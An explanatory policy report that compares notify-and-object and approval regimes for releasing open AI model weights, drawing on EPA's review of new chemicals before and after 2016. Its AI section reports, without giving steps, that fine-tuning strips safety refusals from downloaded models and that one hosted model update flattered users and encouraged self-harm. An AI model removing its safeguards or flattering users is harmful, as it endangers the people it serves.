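# Premarket notification versus premarket approval for releasing AI model weights

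## What a release of model weights is, and two ways to review it beforehand

Premarket notification and premarket approval are two ways for a government to review a product before it reaches the public. Under premarket notification, the maker tells an agency what it intends to release, waits a fixed time, and may then go ahead unless the agency objects. Under premarket approval, the maker must wait for a favourable decision, however long that takes. American agencies have used both designs for decades, on industrial chemicals, drugs, medical devices and genetically engineered plants. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The choice is most urgent when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a pre-release review of the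 most capable models that is voluntary in name, according to *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, a commentary from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight releases

A language model is a very large calculation. A computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called model weights, and produces new text. During training, a program adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, and whoever has the file can run the model.

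Most people use hosted AI models. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. Some hosts also let customers train the model further without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training code and data private. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware.

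### Why nobody can undo a release

A host can watch how people use a model, limit that use, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and cannot withdraw in the same way. When the paper was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing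 models. A host can act even faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in the world after the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Microsoft has tried at least twice to withdraw something it had published. In April 2024 its researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded and reposted it, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released *VibeVoice*, a speech generator that could turn a script into ninety minutes of conversation among up to four voices. Eleven days later Microsoft removed the code because it had found people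 using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. Someone had uploaded a copy of the largest version the day before the removal, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a collection that still offers that copy under the original licence. Another user's *VibeVoice* duplicates the same upload.

Copying matters more because users can change their copies, including the developer's safeguards. Developers usually protect a model by adding filters that screen requests and answers, and by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The filters are separate programs, so a person running a downloaded copy can leave them out. The trained refusals are in the weights, which the user can change by fine-tuning, meaning continuing the training briefly on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, as the US Commerce Department's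 telecommunications agency, NTIA, explained in a 2024 report on open models.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make the process more laborious. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened with harmless training data. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, adds that the largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that the danger of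 deliberate misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

Users also find wordings that get past the refusals of hosted models. But the host can fix such a flaw for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model after release. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. That number shows how fast copies spread but very little about how they are used, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once and runs a large service on its own machines adds only one to the count. People also modify the copies, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of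 downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more modifications away from the original.

Recall has some effect. When a site such as Hugging Face takes a model down, casual users may never find another copy, and very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. But a determined user can easily find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls, so there was no central site to remove it from. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a hosted model at any later date but can never close an open one. That asymmetry is the main argument for reviewing a model before its release, while both options are still available.

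### What waiting costs

Waiting also delays benefits that people want. The benefits to research are the easiest to measure, and a great deal of research now depends on released weights. Scientists who have the weights can examine a model's inner workings, rerun an experiment years later and check a developer's safety claims, none of which a company hosting the model has to allow. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found an open-weight model in 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models, and in 87.2% of those that used several. Dunivin warns against reading this as a conversion to open science, since Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen account for most of the recent growth and researchers may choose them for price or language.

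Open weights also put pressure on prices, because any company can run the same model and undercut the others. Each major open release has led to measurable price cuts at closed competitors, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what AI companies charge. The researchers Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, and found that closed models took close to 80% of the usage and nearly 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Those shares imply that customers paid about a sixth as much per unit of text for open models, yet mostly chose closed ones. Some open models may not save customers money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model published in July 2026, offered no clear economic advantage over rival frontier models after accounting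 for its speed and the amount of text it generates.

The remaining benefits come from running a model on one's own machines. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending records to anyone else. Hugging Face used an open-weight model this way in July 2026, after AI agents had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with leading hosted models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as a second advantage that the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company's own machines. If a review had held such a model back for a year, nobody would have noticed the lost benefit.

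NTIA weighed these considerations in its 2024 report, which compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, possibly by requiring government approval beforehand; monitoring the models and building the capacity to respond; and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It recommended monitoring, with no immediate restriction. It reasoned in part that rules in one country do little if developers elsewhere keep publishing, and that investment and talent might move to those places. That advice is now dated. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

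Two of NTIA's ideas have outlasted the recommendation. The first is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. A model that can do only what ten others already do adds little risk, however alarming it looks alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a large amount. The second idea is that the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

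### The same model under two regimes

Larkspur, an invented company, has finished a model and wants to publish its weights. On 1 March it sends a government agency a file that describes the model and gives the results of tests for help with cyberattacks and with making dangerous pathogens. Larkspur ran all the tests on the model as it stands and did not test what the model can do once somebody has fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests. The agency has 90 days to review the file, but its staff have too many files, and on 30 May they have not reached a decision.

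In a notify-and-object regime, Larkspur may publish on 31 May unless the agency has objected in time, on grounds that the statute recognises and with the evidence available. The missing test may not have been enough to support an objection.

Under an approval regime, Larkspur may not publish the weights on or after 31 May unless the agency has approved the release. The company now has a reason to run the missing test, because that is probably the quickest way to get a decision. If the model is harmless, the delay has no benefit, and researchers and small firms go without the model in the meantime.

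When agency staff finish their review on time and have good evidence, both regimes lead to the same result. If the evidence is worrying, the agency objects under notify-and-object or refuses under approval, and if it is reassuring, the release goes ahead under both. The regimes differ when the agency is late or cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. A mistake under notify-and-object may then release a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw, whereas a mistake under approval prolongs a delay that the agency can end on any day by deciding.

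The type of regime a statute creates depends on whether a company can go ahead if the regulator does not reply, whatever terms the statute uses. A "licence" that comes into force automatically after 90 days without a reply creates a notify-and-object regime, while a "notice" creates an approval regime if the company must still wait for an official finding after filing it.

### Six questions to ask of any review

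Because the labels are unreliable, it is better to compare systems by what happens at each step.

1. What triggers review? It might be every release, or only models above some threshold of size or tested ability. Size is a poor guide to some harms: NTIA pointed out that people make abusive sexual images with models well below 10 billion parameters, the cut-off in the federal definition it was working with.

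2. Who must produce the evidence? The developer knows the model best and has a reason to present it well. If the burden falls on the agency, the agency needs access to the weights, computing power and staff who can run the tests.

3. What must that party prove? A developer might have to show that a release is safe, or only that its marginal risk is small. An agency might have to show that harm is likely, or merely possible.

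4. What does silence mean? The silence rule fixes what happens when the review period ends without a decision. In Larkspur's case it decided everything.

5. What do missing data mean? The missing-data rule covers the file that holds too little to judge the risk. If a gap counts in the developer's favour, a company has reason to leave out the test it fears. If a gap blocks release, the agency must be able to name a test that would fill it, and that is hard here, because reliable ways of measuring how well safeguards survive tampering do not yet exist.

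6. Do conditions or recall work afterwards? An agency can order a factory to stop making a chemical. A condition on published weights binds the developer and has little hold on the strangers who have copies, so most useful conditions have to take effect before publication. The agency could require a staged release, for instance, in which Larkspur offers the model in hosted form for some months and watches for trouble before it puts the file online.

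## EPA's review of new chemicals, 1976 to 2016: silence meant permission

The United States ran a notify-and-object regime for new industrial chemicals for 37 years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a new chemical and then wait 90 days. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start production. EPA reviews normally ended with the company in the position Larkspur was in on 31 May, with the review period over and no reply.

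Congress had good reasons for putting the review before production. According to the legislative record quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), this is the best time to act because nobody has yet been harmed and few jobs or investments depend on the chemical. Congress also declared that chemical makers should be responsible for developing data on their products and that regulation should not unduly impede innovation, but its rules for new chemicals served the second goal much better than the first.

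The EPA began with an inventory of about 62,000 substances already in commerce, which could stay on the market without review. From July 1979 any substance missing from the inventory counted as new, apart from products such as pesticides, drugs and food, which other laws cover.

### From notice to production

Under section 5 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-469* (1976), a company that had developed a new solvent in the 1990s had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before making or importing it. The notice gave the chemical's identity, the intended uses, the expected volume, the byproducts, the number of workers likely to be exposed and the method of disposal, as far as the company knew or could reasonably find out. The company also had to submit any test data in its "possession or control" and describe any other data it knew of, but it did not have to run any tests.

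EPA staff first met to review the notice between days 8 and 12 and discussed its hazards and likely exposures at about the same time. They made an initial decision by day 19 and dropped about 80% of notices from further review at that point, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010). The rest went through a more detailed review and reached a final decision meeting around day 80.

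The agency could extend the review by up to 90 more days for good cause. It had to publish its reasons, which the company could challenge in court. When the period ended, the company could go ahead without a certificate or letter. It notified the EPA within 30 days of starting production, and the EPA added the solvent to the inventory as an existing chemical, like the other 62,000.

The EPA usually did not have to explain why it let the review period expire. Section 5(g), as it stood in the United States Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2010), required the EPA to publish its reasons for not acting only in special cases, such as a notice about a significant new use of a known chemical. Even in those cases, the company could start before the EPA published them.

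To object to a new chemical, the EPA had to act early. Its main tool was section 5(e), which let it propose an order banning or limiting production until it received the missing information. It had to propose the order at least 45 days before the review period ended, which in a 90-day review meant by day 45, more than a month before the final decision meeting. Staff who needed longer had to extend the period, go to court, or persuade the company to suspend the review.

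The company could also keep a proposed order from taking effect by filing specific objections within 30 days. The EPA then had to ask a federal judge for an injunction, unless the objections convinced it that it lacked grounds. The judge could block production during the case.

A stronger power, section 5(f), applied when the EPA had a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. The agency used it to restrict only four new chemicals, all in 1984, which were metalworking fluid ingredients that formed a cancer-causing substance when mixed with nitrites.

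### Who had to produce the evidence

To demand tests on a new chemical through a 5(e) order, the EPA had to make two findings. The first was that the available information was insufficient for a reasoned evaluation. The second was either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", a phrase that TSCA left undefined, or that companies would make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment would be substantially exposed to it.

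Even a 5(e) order did not strictly compel testing. It kept the chemical off the market, or under restrictions, until the company chose to test. The EPA could order tests directly under section 4, but only by writing a regulation and making similar findings about risk or exposure. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, such a regulation took two to ten years to finish. The EPA had required tests this way for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its inventory.

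The missing-data rule therefore favoured the company. A lack of data did not delay production unless the EPA had some evidence of risk or exposure. Companies also had to submit the results of any tests they ran, good or bad, which gave a company that suspected its chemical was harmful another reason not to test it.

Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, called this a "Catch-22" because the EPA needed evidence of possible harm before it could ask for evidence of harm. His example was a consent order, the negotiated form of a 5(e) order, for a carbon nanotube. The company had submitted no test data. Other studies had suggested that certain nanotubes act like asbestos in the body, so the EPA found a possible risk to health, required one test and restricted workplace exposure. It had no comparable evidence about the environment, so it concluded that it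 expected no significant environmental effects and required no environmental tests. This was only one order, and Denison could read it only because the EPA took the unusual step of releasing a redacted copy, but he reports that agency staff told him the reasoning was ordinary.

The law did offer two ways out of the circle, but both could fail for the same chemical. The EPA could rely on exposure instead of toxicity, or it could infer a possible risk from similar chemicals that somebody had already tested. The exposure finding relied largely on the company's own forecast of production and use, which the company made before it had any customers and did not have to correct if sales grew. The EPA could not infer a risk from similar chemicals if nobody had tested any. Denison's objection is therefore strongest for a substance that starts out in small amounts and resembles nothing already tested.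 A regulator would also learn the most from testing such a substance.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

Because it received so few test results, the EPA became expert at predicting a new chemical's hazards from the known effects of chemicals with similar structures, a method toxicologists call structure-activity analysis. Computer models estimated properties such as how easily a substance dissolves in water from the fragments that make up its molecule. Staff used their judgement to decide which tested chemical was the best guide to the untested one. They then combined the predicted hazard with estimates of how much of the substance would escape and who would come into contact with it.

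The method could be powerful when the comparison was close. Among the early notices that the Office of Technology Assessment examined, formal EPA action kept nine chemicals out of production. Six were phthalates, a family with some members that had just caused cancer in animal tests, and two were dyes based on benzidine, long known to cause cancer in humans.

The EPA's method of predicting toxicity was much weaker for substances without good data on similar chemicals. Denison lists highly fluorinated compounds, inorganic chemicals, surfactants and mixtures among the classes for which models did not work or did not exist. For one chemical, dichloroacetyl chloride, the method underestimated short-term toxicity to aquatic life by a factor of a thousand.

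In a joint project, the EPA and the European Community compared the EPA's predictions for 144 new chemicals with European test results. European law required companies to submit a basic set of test results for any new chemical sold in quantities above one tonne a year. The EPA's screening team assessed the 144 chemicals by its usual methods. EPA (1993) reported the findings in *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships*.

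| Property or effect | Predictions that agreed with tests |
|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (damage to genes) | 94%, after a review of disagreements |
| Biodegradability | 93% |
| Acute effects on health (poisoning, irritation, sensitisation) | 78–88%, depending on the effect |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82% |
| Short-term toxicity to daphnia (water fleas) | 71% |
| Solubility in water | 68% |
| Vapour pressure (how readily it evaporates) | 63% |
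| Log P (preference for fatty over watery surroundings) | about 60% |
| Systemic toxicity (harm from repeated doses over 28 days) | 57% |

For physical properties and for toxicity to fish and daphnia, a prediction counted as agreeing with a test if it was within a factor of ten of the test result. For systemic toxicity, both had to have the same rating on a five-level scale from "low" to "high" concern.

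The 94% agreement on mutagenicity is a somewhat favorable reading of the results. The predictions and tests at first disagreed on 21 of the 144 chemicals, which is 85% agreement. EPA staff then argued that the European tests had probably missed a real effect in 12 of those cases, because the test systems were known to be insensitive to those kinds of chemical. Counting the 12 as agreements raised the figure to 94%. That may be fair, but six chemicals that the EPA had rated as a low concern still tested positive.

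Systemic toxicity matters more because workers and consumers are least likely to notice this kind of slow damage. For 27% of the 138 chemicals compared, the EPA predicted low concern but the animal study indicated higher concern. The EPA overestimated the concern in 14% of cases. Of the 41 chemicals that it underrated, 26 were off by one step. The other 15, about one in nine of all the chemicals compared, were off by two or more.

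EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. The fish results fit that claim, but the health results do not. When EPA combined all its health concerns into one rating for each chemical, it rated 19% of the chemicals too low and 4% too high. EPA concluded that it should use caution with systemic predictions and consider requiring a repeated-dose test when it expected moderate or greater exposure.

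The study may have understated the accuracy of the EPA's predictions in its ordinary work. The European sample contained more pesticides and drugs, and far fewer polymers, than American notices. The European tests often used the product as sold, with its solvents and impurities, while the EPA had predicted the behaviour of the pure chemical. The study also covered only hazard, not exposure. A chemical whose hazard the EPA underestimated might still have been safe to use if hardly anyone came into contact with it.

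Prediction also had one advantage over the fixed list of European tests, which did not cover cancer, birth defects, nerve damage or harm to fertility. The EPA raised concerns about at least one of these harms for 66 of 143 chemicals, a proportion that European officials called "a considerable source of disquiet". Nobody could say how many of the 66 predictions were right, because the chemicals had not been tested for these harms.

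The European side considered using predictions for biodegradability and some other properties, and kept its required tests for the rest. This was partly because twelve national authorities could not be relied on to make such judgements consistently, as a skilled team that had worked together for years in one agency could. It also suggested a rule for any wider use of prediction: a company could accept a hazard label because of its chemical's structure, but could not avoid one that way. The EPA used predictions both for and against chemicals, and four in five notices left the process at an early stage largely because of them.

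### What the notices held and what the EPA did

GAO reported in 2005, citing EPA estimates, that most premanufacture notices contained no test data and about 15% contained health or safety data. Five years later, EPA managers told the Office of Inspector General that about half of notices had no test data and close to 85% had no toxicity data. Denison puts the share without any test data at 67%.

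The most careful count is an older one, published in 1983 by the Office of Technology Assessment. It covered 740 notices, including all those the EPA received in the first two years. It found at least one item of toxicity data in 53% of the notices, but only 17% had any test that bore on cancer, birth defects or mutations, the three harms that Congress had singled out for special concern. The overall share is higher than in later counts, probably because the office counted even a single skin-irritation test as toxicity data.

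Companies submitted toxicity data more often for chemicals that they later put into production, for consumer products, and for non-polymers, which tend to be more hazardous than polymers. Defenders of the programme could take this as a sign that companies tested where testing mattered, but about 30% of notices for non-polymers meant for consumer use in amounts above 10,000 kilograms a year had no toxicity data.

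GAO counted some action by the EPA on about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted by 2004:

- Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, some of them after learning that the EPA planned to impose controls.
- The EPA issued orders for more than 1,200 chemicals, requiring workplace controls, or tests once production reached a set volume.
- For about 570 chemicals it issued only a significant new use rule (SNUR), which requires any company to give notice before using the chemical in a listed new way.

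That is 11% of notices, and the share rose before the old law ended. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 notices, 1,729 consent orders, 1,557 SNURs without a consent order and 2,082 withdrawals in the face of action. Those actions equal 13% of notices. Subtracting the September 2004 totals in EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* leaves about 1,850 actions and 7,600 notices for the last twelve years, or nearly one action for every four notices.

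More than half of those later actions were SNURs without a consent order, and some may concern notices from earlier years. A SNUR of this kind let the company make the chemical as described in its notice and was meant to catch later changes. An earlier GAO review, written before the EPA had issued any SNURs for new chemicals, pointed out that without one, once a chemical had passed review, any company could make it for any purpose and in any quantity without telling the agency. If SNURs are left out, the share of notices that ended in a withdrawal or an order rises only from 9% before the autumn of 2004 to 11% after it.

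These percentages cannot show whether the EPA acted often enough. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about the programme's first three years, when the EPA had acted on 66 notices, or about 4.4%. Whether that figure seemed too high or too low depended on how many new chemicals a reader thought were dangerous. To settle the question, a panel of scientists would have had to review individual decisions and judge whether more data would have changed them. The office outlined such a study in the last chapter of its report.

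### The case for the old design

Industry groups praised the programme, and one trade association recommended it to Congress as a model for reforming the rest of TSCA. One argument for it is speed, since a company knew it would normally wait 90 days and seldom more than 180. Industry representatives told GAO that timely decisions were especially important for chemicals with short commercial lives. Toxicity tests could take over a year, so requiring them for every chemical would have made the wait much longer.

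The figures show that the reviews were quick but give little evidence of whether the decisions were right. For 2005 and 2006 the EPA reported to Congress that 100% of the new chemicals entering commerce posed no unreasonable risk. It calculated this by checking whether its reviews would have caught the hazards that companies had since reported. About 30 such reports a year concerned chemicals that had been through the review. TSCA required companies to report any substantial risk they discovered but not to look for one, so a chemical that nobody had studied counted as a success.

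Some companies also failed to report what they knew. DuPont paid $10.5 million in 2005 to settle claims that it had withheld evidence of substantial risk from a chemical between 1981 and 2001. The EPA learned of this from a lawyer suing on behalf of people in Ohio and West Virginia. In 2008 the agency carried out 56 core TSCA inspections, while the Office of Inspector General estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of regulated businesses.

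Low cost is a stronger point in the system's favor. In 2008 the EPA spent about $12.7 million reviewing notices, when it received roughly 1,500 a year, so each review cost about $8,000. Companies paid a fee of at most $2,500, or $100 for a small business. Fees covered about 11% of the total, and taxpayers paid the rest. GAO estimated that some toxicity tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Assuming $200,000 a chemical, a requirement to test all 1,500 would have cost companies $300 million a year. Much of that money would have gone to testing harmless substances, which would not have reduced any risk.

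That comparison assumes the only alternative was to test everything, but Europe had already tied its testing requirements to production. Required tests began above one tonne a year and increased as production grew, so the expensive studies fell on the chemicals that reached the most people. The EPA also tied tests to production volume in some of its orders, but it could do so only after making the findings that section 5(e) required.

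Defenders also point to what the EPA achieved without formal orders, especially the 2,082 notices that companies withdrew. Many of these withdrawals came after the EPA had asked for tests or signalled that controls were coming. One company withdrew its notice in the early 1980s because it did not want to become the target of the first 5(f) order. The agency had more influence than its narrow legal powers suggest. But a withdrawal does not show that a chemical was dangerous. Industry reviewers told the Office of Technology Assessment that the price of the requested tests was reason enough to withdraw, and an EPA official told GAO that companies often doubted they would recover the cost. Some withdrawals must have kept harmful products off the market, and others probably ended useful ones that companies did not want to pay to defend.

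Bargaining before the deadline worked the same way. The EPA could threaten an order that stopped production until the company supplied data, and a company eager to start selling had good reason to settle. Early settlements were often modest. One firm put a warning label on a chemical that had tested positive for mutagenicity, and another told home hobbyists to wear rubber gloves. In about 300 cases up to 2004, or about 1% of notices, companies agreed to suspend the review period and run tests at the EPA's request. This was the old design at its best, because the company paid for the evidence and the agency read it before deciding. But the agency could bargain only over chemicals it already suspected, and for most of them its suspicion came from the same kind of prediction that had underrated the systemic toxicity of 41 of the 138 chemicals in the European comparison.

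The EPA could correct a mistake by restricting a chemical after it reached the market, but it almost never did. Once a substance was on the inventory, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that the proposed restriction was the least burdensome one that would work. GAO found in 2005 that the EPA had regulated only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in this way, and none since 1990. One was asbestos. The EPA spent ten years on the rule, reviewed more than 100 studies and banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that it had not justified the ban. After that, a chemical that the EPA mistakenly let through its 90-day review was likely to stay on the market. In June 2016, Congress changed what had to happen before a new chemical could reach the market.

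## EPA's review of new chemicals since 2016: no manufacture without a finding

On 22 June 2016, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act changed the EPA's notify-and-object regime for new chemicals into an approval regime. Companies still file premanufacture notices, but the EPA must now review every notice and make one of five findings about the chemical's risk. A company may not start manufacturing until the agency has made its finding and taken any action that goes with it. *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), the EPA rule that later wrote these requirements into the agency's procedures, says that the EPA's obligations "fundamentally changed".

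### Five findings and what follows from each

EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out the possible findings and their consequences.

| What the EPA finds | What the EPA must do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Act under section 5(f) to protect against the risk, if necessary with a ban | Only what the order or rule allows |
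| The available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only what the order allows |
| Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only what the order allows |
| Companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and the environment or people may have substantial exposure to it | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only what the order allows |
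| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Notify the company and publish the finding | Start at once, even before the 90 days are over |

The EPA cannot consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. It must consider groups who face more exposure or suffer more harm than most people, such as workers or pregnant women. It must also judge the chemical under its "conditions of use", which include the uses a company intends, known uses and uses the EPA can reasonably foresee.

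Missing data now counts against the company, because a lack of information is enough by itself to require an order from EPA. This ends the circular problem that Denison called a Catch-22. For example, an untested solvent unlike any chemical already tested now needs an order before it can reach the market.

The new rule is less strict than it sounds. An order has to restrict the chemical only as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, so it can let the company start manufacturing at once on the condition that, for instance, workers wear gloves or the company does tests later. Congress also didn't require a minimum set of tests. The EPA can decide that predictions from similar chemicals give it enough information, and it can make a "not likely" finding on a notice that includes no toxicity tests.

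The rule on EPA silence changed more completely. If the EPA misses its deadline, which is still 90 days, or at most 180 if extended, it must still make its finding, and the company must wait for it. The EPA must also refund the company's fee, unless the company failed to provide required information or otherwise unduly delayed the review.

The refund does little to make the EPA faster. It is little help to a company that has lost a year of sales, and it takes money from an office that is already behind. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said at a March 2026 hearing that fees pay for 25% of the new chemicals programme (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026).

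### What the EPA has decided

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* covers the period from the 2016 law to 1 April 2025. The table gives the full fiscal years, each of which begins the previous October.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Not allowed, or not before testing | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
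| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 92 | 1 | 49 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 83 | 0 | 30 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 |

The EPA completed 2,267 reviews over the whole period. About 34% ended in a "not likely" finding, 45% in an order or a ban, and 21% in a withdrawal by the company. Under the old law, the EPA had issued consent orders for about 4% of notices.

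Only 23 of the 1,801 findings led to orders that kept a substance off the market, either altogether or until the company had tested it. Ten of those came in fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court overturned nine of them because the EPA had used its powers over new uses to regulate a process that a company had run for decades. Nearly all the other orders let the company start under restrictions, and some required tests later.

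CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club challenged this practice in an August 2026 lawsuit over two consent orders for chemicals used to make semiconductors, according to *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026). The orders let the companies start production but not continue beyond set time limits unless they or an industry consortium submit test results. Earthjustice, which announced the suit, says the EPA identified possible cancer and nerve damage and admitted that it lacked the information to calculate the risks. The orders are an improvement on the old law, under which the EPA might have let both chemicals through without restrictions. But workers will be handling the chemicals before anyone has the test results, though the EPA can stop later production if the results are bad.

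The table also shows how much the outcome depends on who applies the law. The EPA cleared 16% of completed cases without restrictions in fiscal year 2018, 66% in 2019 and 14% in 2023, although Congress did not change the statute during that time.

Much of the swing came from how the EPA interpreted the phrase "reasonably foreseen". In 2019 and 2020 it often based its finding on the uses that the company intended. If it worried about another use, such as spraying a chemical that the company planned to keep in closed equipment, it could write a significant new use rule (SNUR) for that use and still find the chemical "not likely" to present a risk. Environmental groups, including Denison's Environmental Defense Fund, objected that the law required the EPA to consider foreseeable uses in the finding itself. An order can require the company to run tests, while a SNUR requires only another notice.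 In March 2021 the EPA announced that it would stop using SNURs in place of orders this way.

The complaint now comes from industry. The EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings in the first half of 2026, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). In every other completed review, the agency found that the substance or use "may present" an unreasonable risk.

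Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at the EPA and now works for the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, argued industry's case before the Senate committee. He said the EPA waives restrictions only when a chemical has a low hazard for both health and the environment, regardless of how much contact people have with it. He compared this to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks and swimmers are both in the ocean. He accepts restrictions against harms that workers cannot anticipate, such as damage to fertility, but thinks ordinary workplace rules can deal with irritation and flammability.

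Engler's description fits the figures for recent years. He also told the senators that the EPA had worked this way "across four administrations", but in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 it cleared 444 of 721 completed cases without restrictions, some of them with a SNUR. An approval requirement determines who has to wait, but it leaves the regulator wide discretion over how much risk to accept.

Some of the pressure on the EPA has therefore shifted from how quickly it decides to what it finds. In 2021 several EPA scientists who assessed new chemicals alleged that managers had pressed them to play down hazards and deleted some from their assessments. The agency's inspector general reported in 2023 that the EPA lacked complete guidance for keeping its new-chemical decisions consistent. In September 2024 the office found that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists. This finding supports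 their account of how managers treated dissent, but it does not establish that any chemical received the wrong finding.

### The backlog

GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within the 90-day deadline since 2017, and partly blamed poor workforce planning. In January 2025, GAO recommended that the EPA set up a systematic process for managing and assessing the programme's performance.

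The newest figures come from outside EPA, whose own page stops in April 2025. Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 pending submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. That total includes applications for exemptions from the full review. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page by the industry's main trade association, counts only full notices. On 28 May 2026 it listed 453, of which 416 were more than 90 days old and 307 more than a year old.

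The council's figure of 92% past the deadline somewhat overstates the typical delay because it counts pending cases. A notice that takes two years to review is eight times as likely to be pending on any given day as one that takes 90 days, so the count includes too many slow ones. GAO's figure covers completed reviews, so it doesn't have this problem, yet it is nearly as bad.

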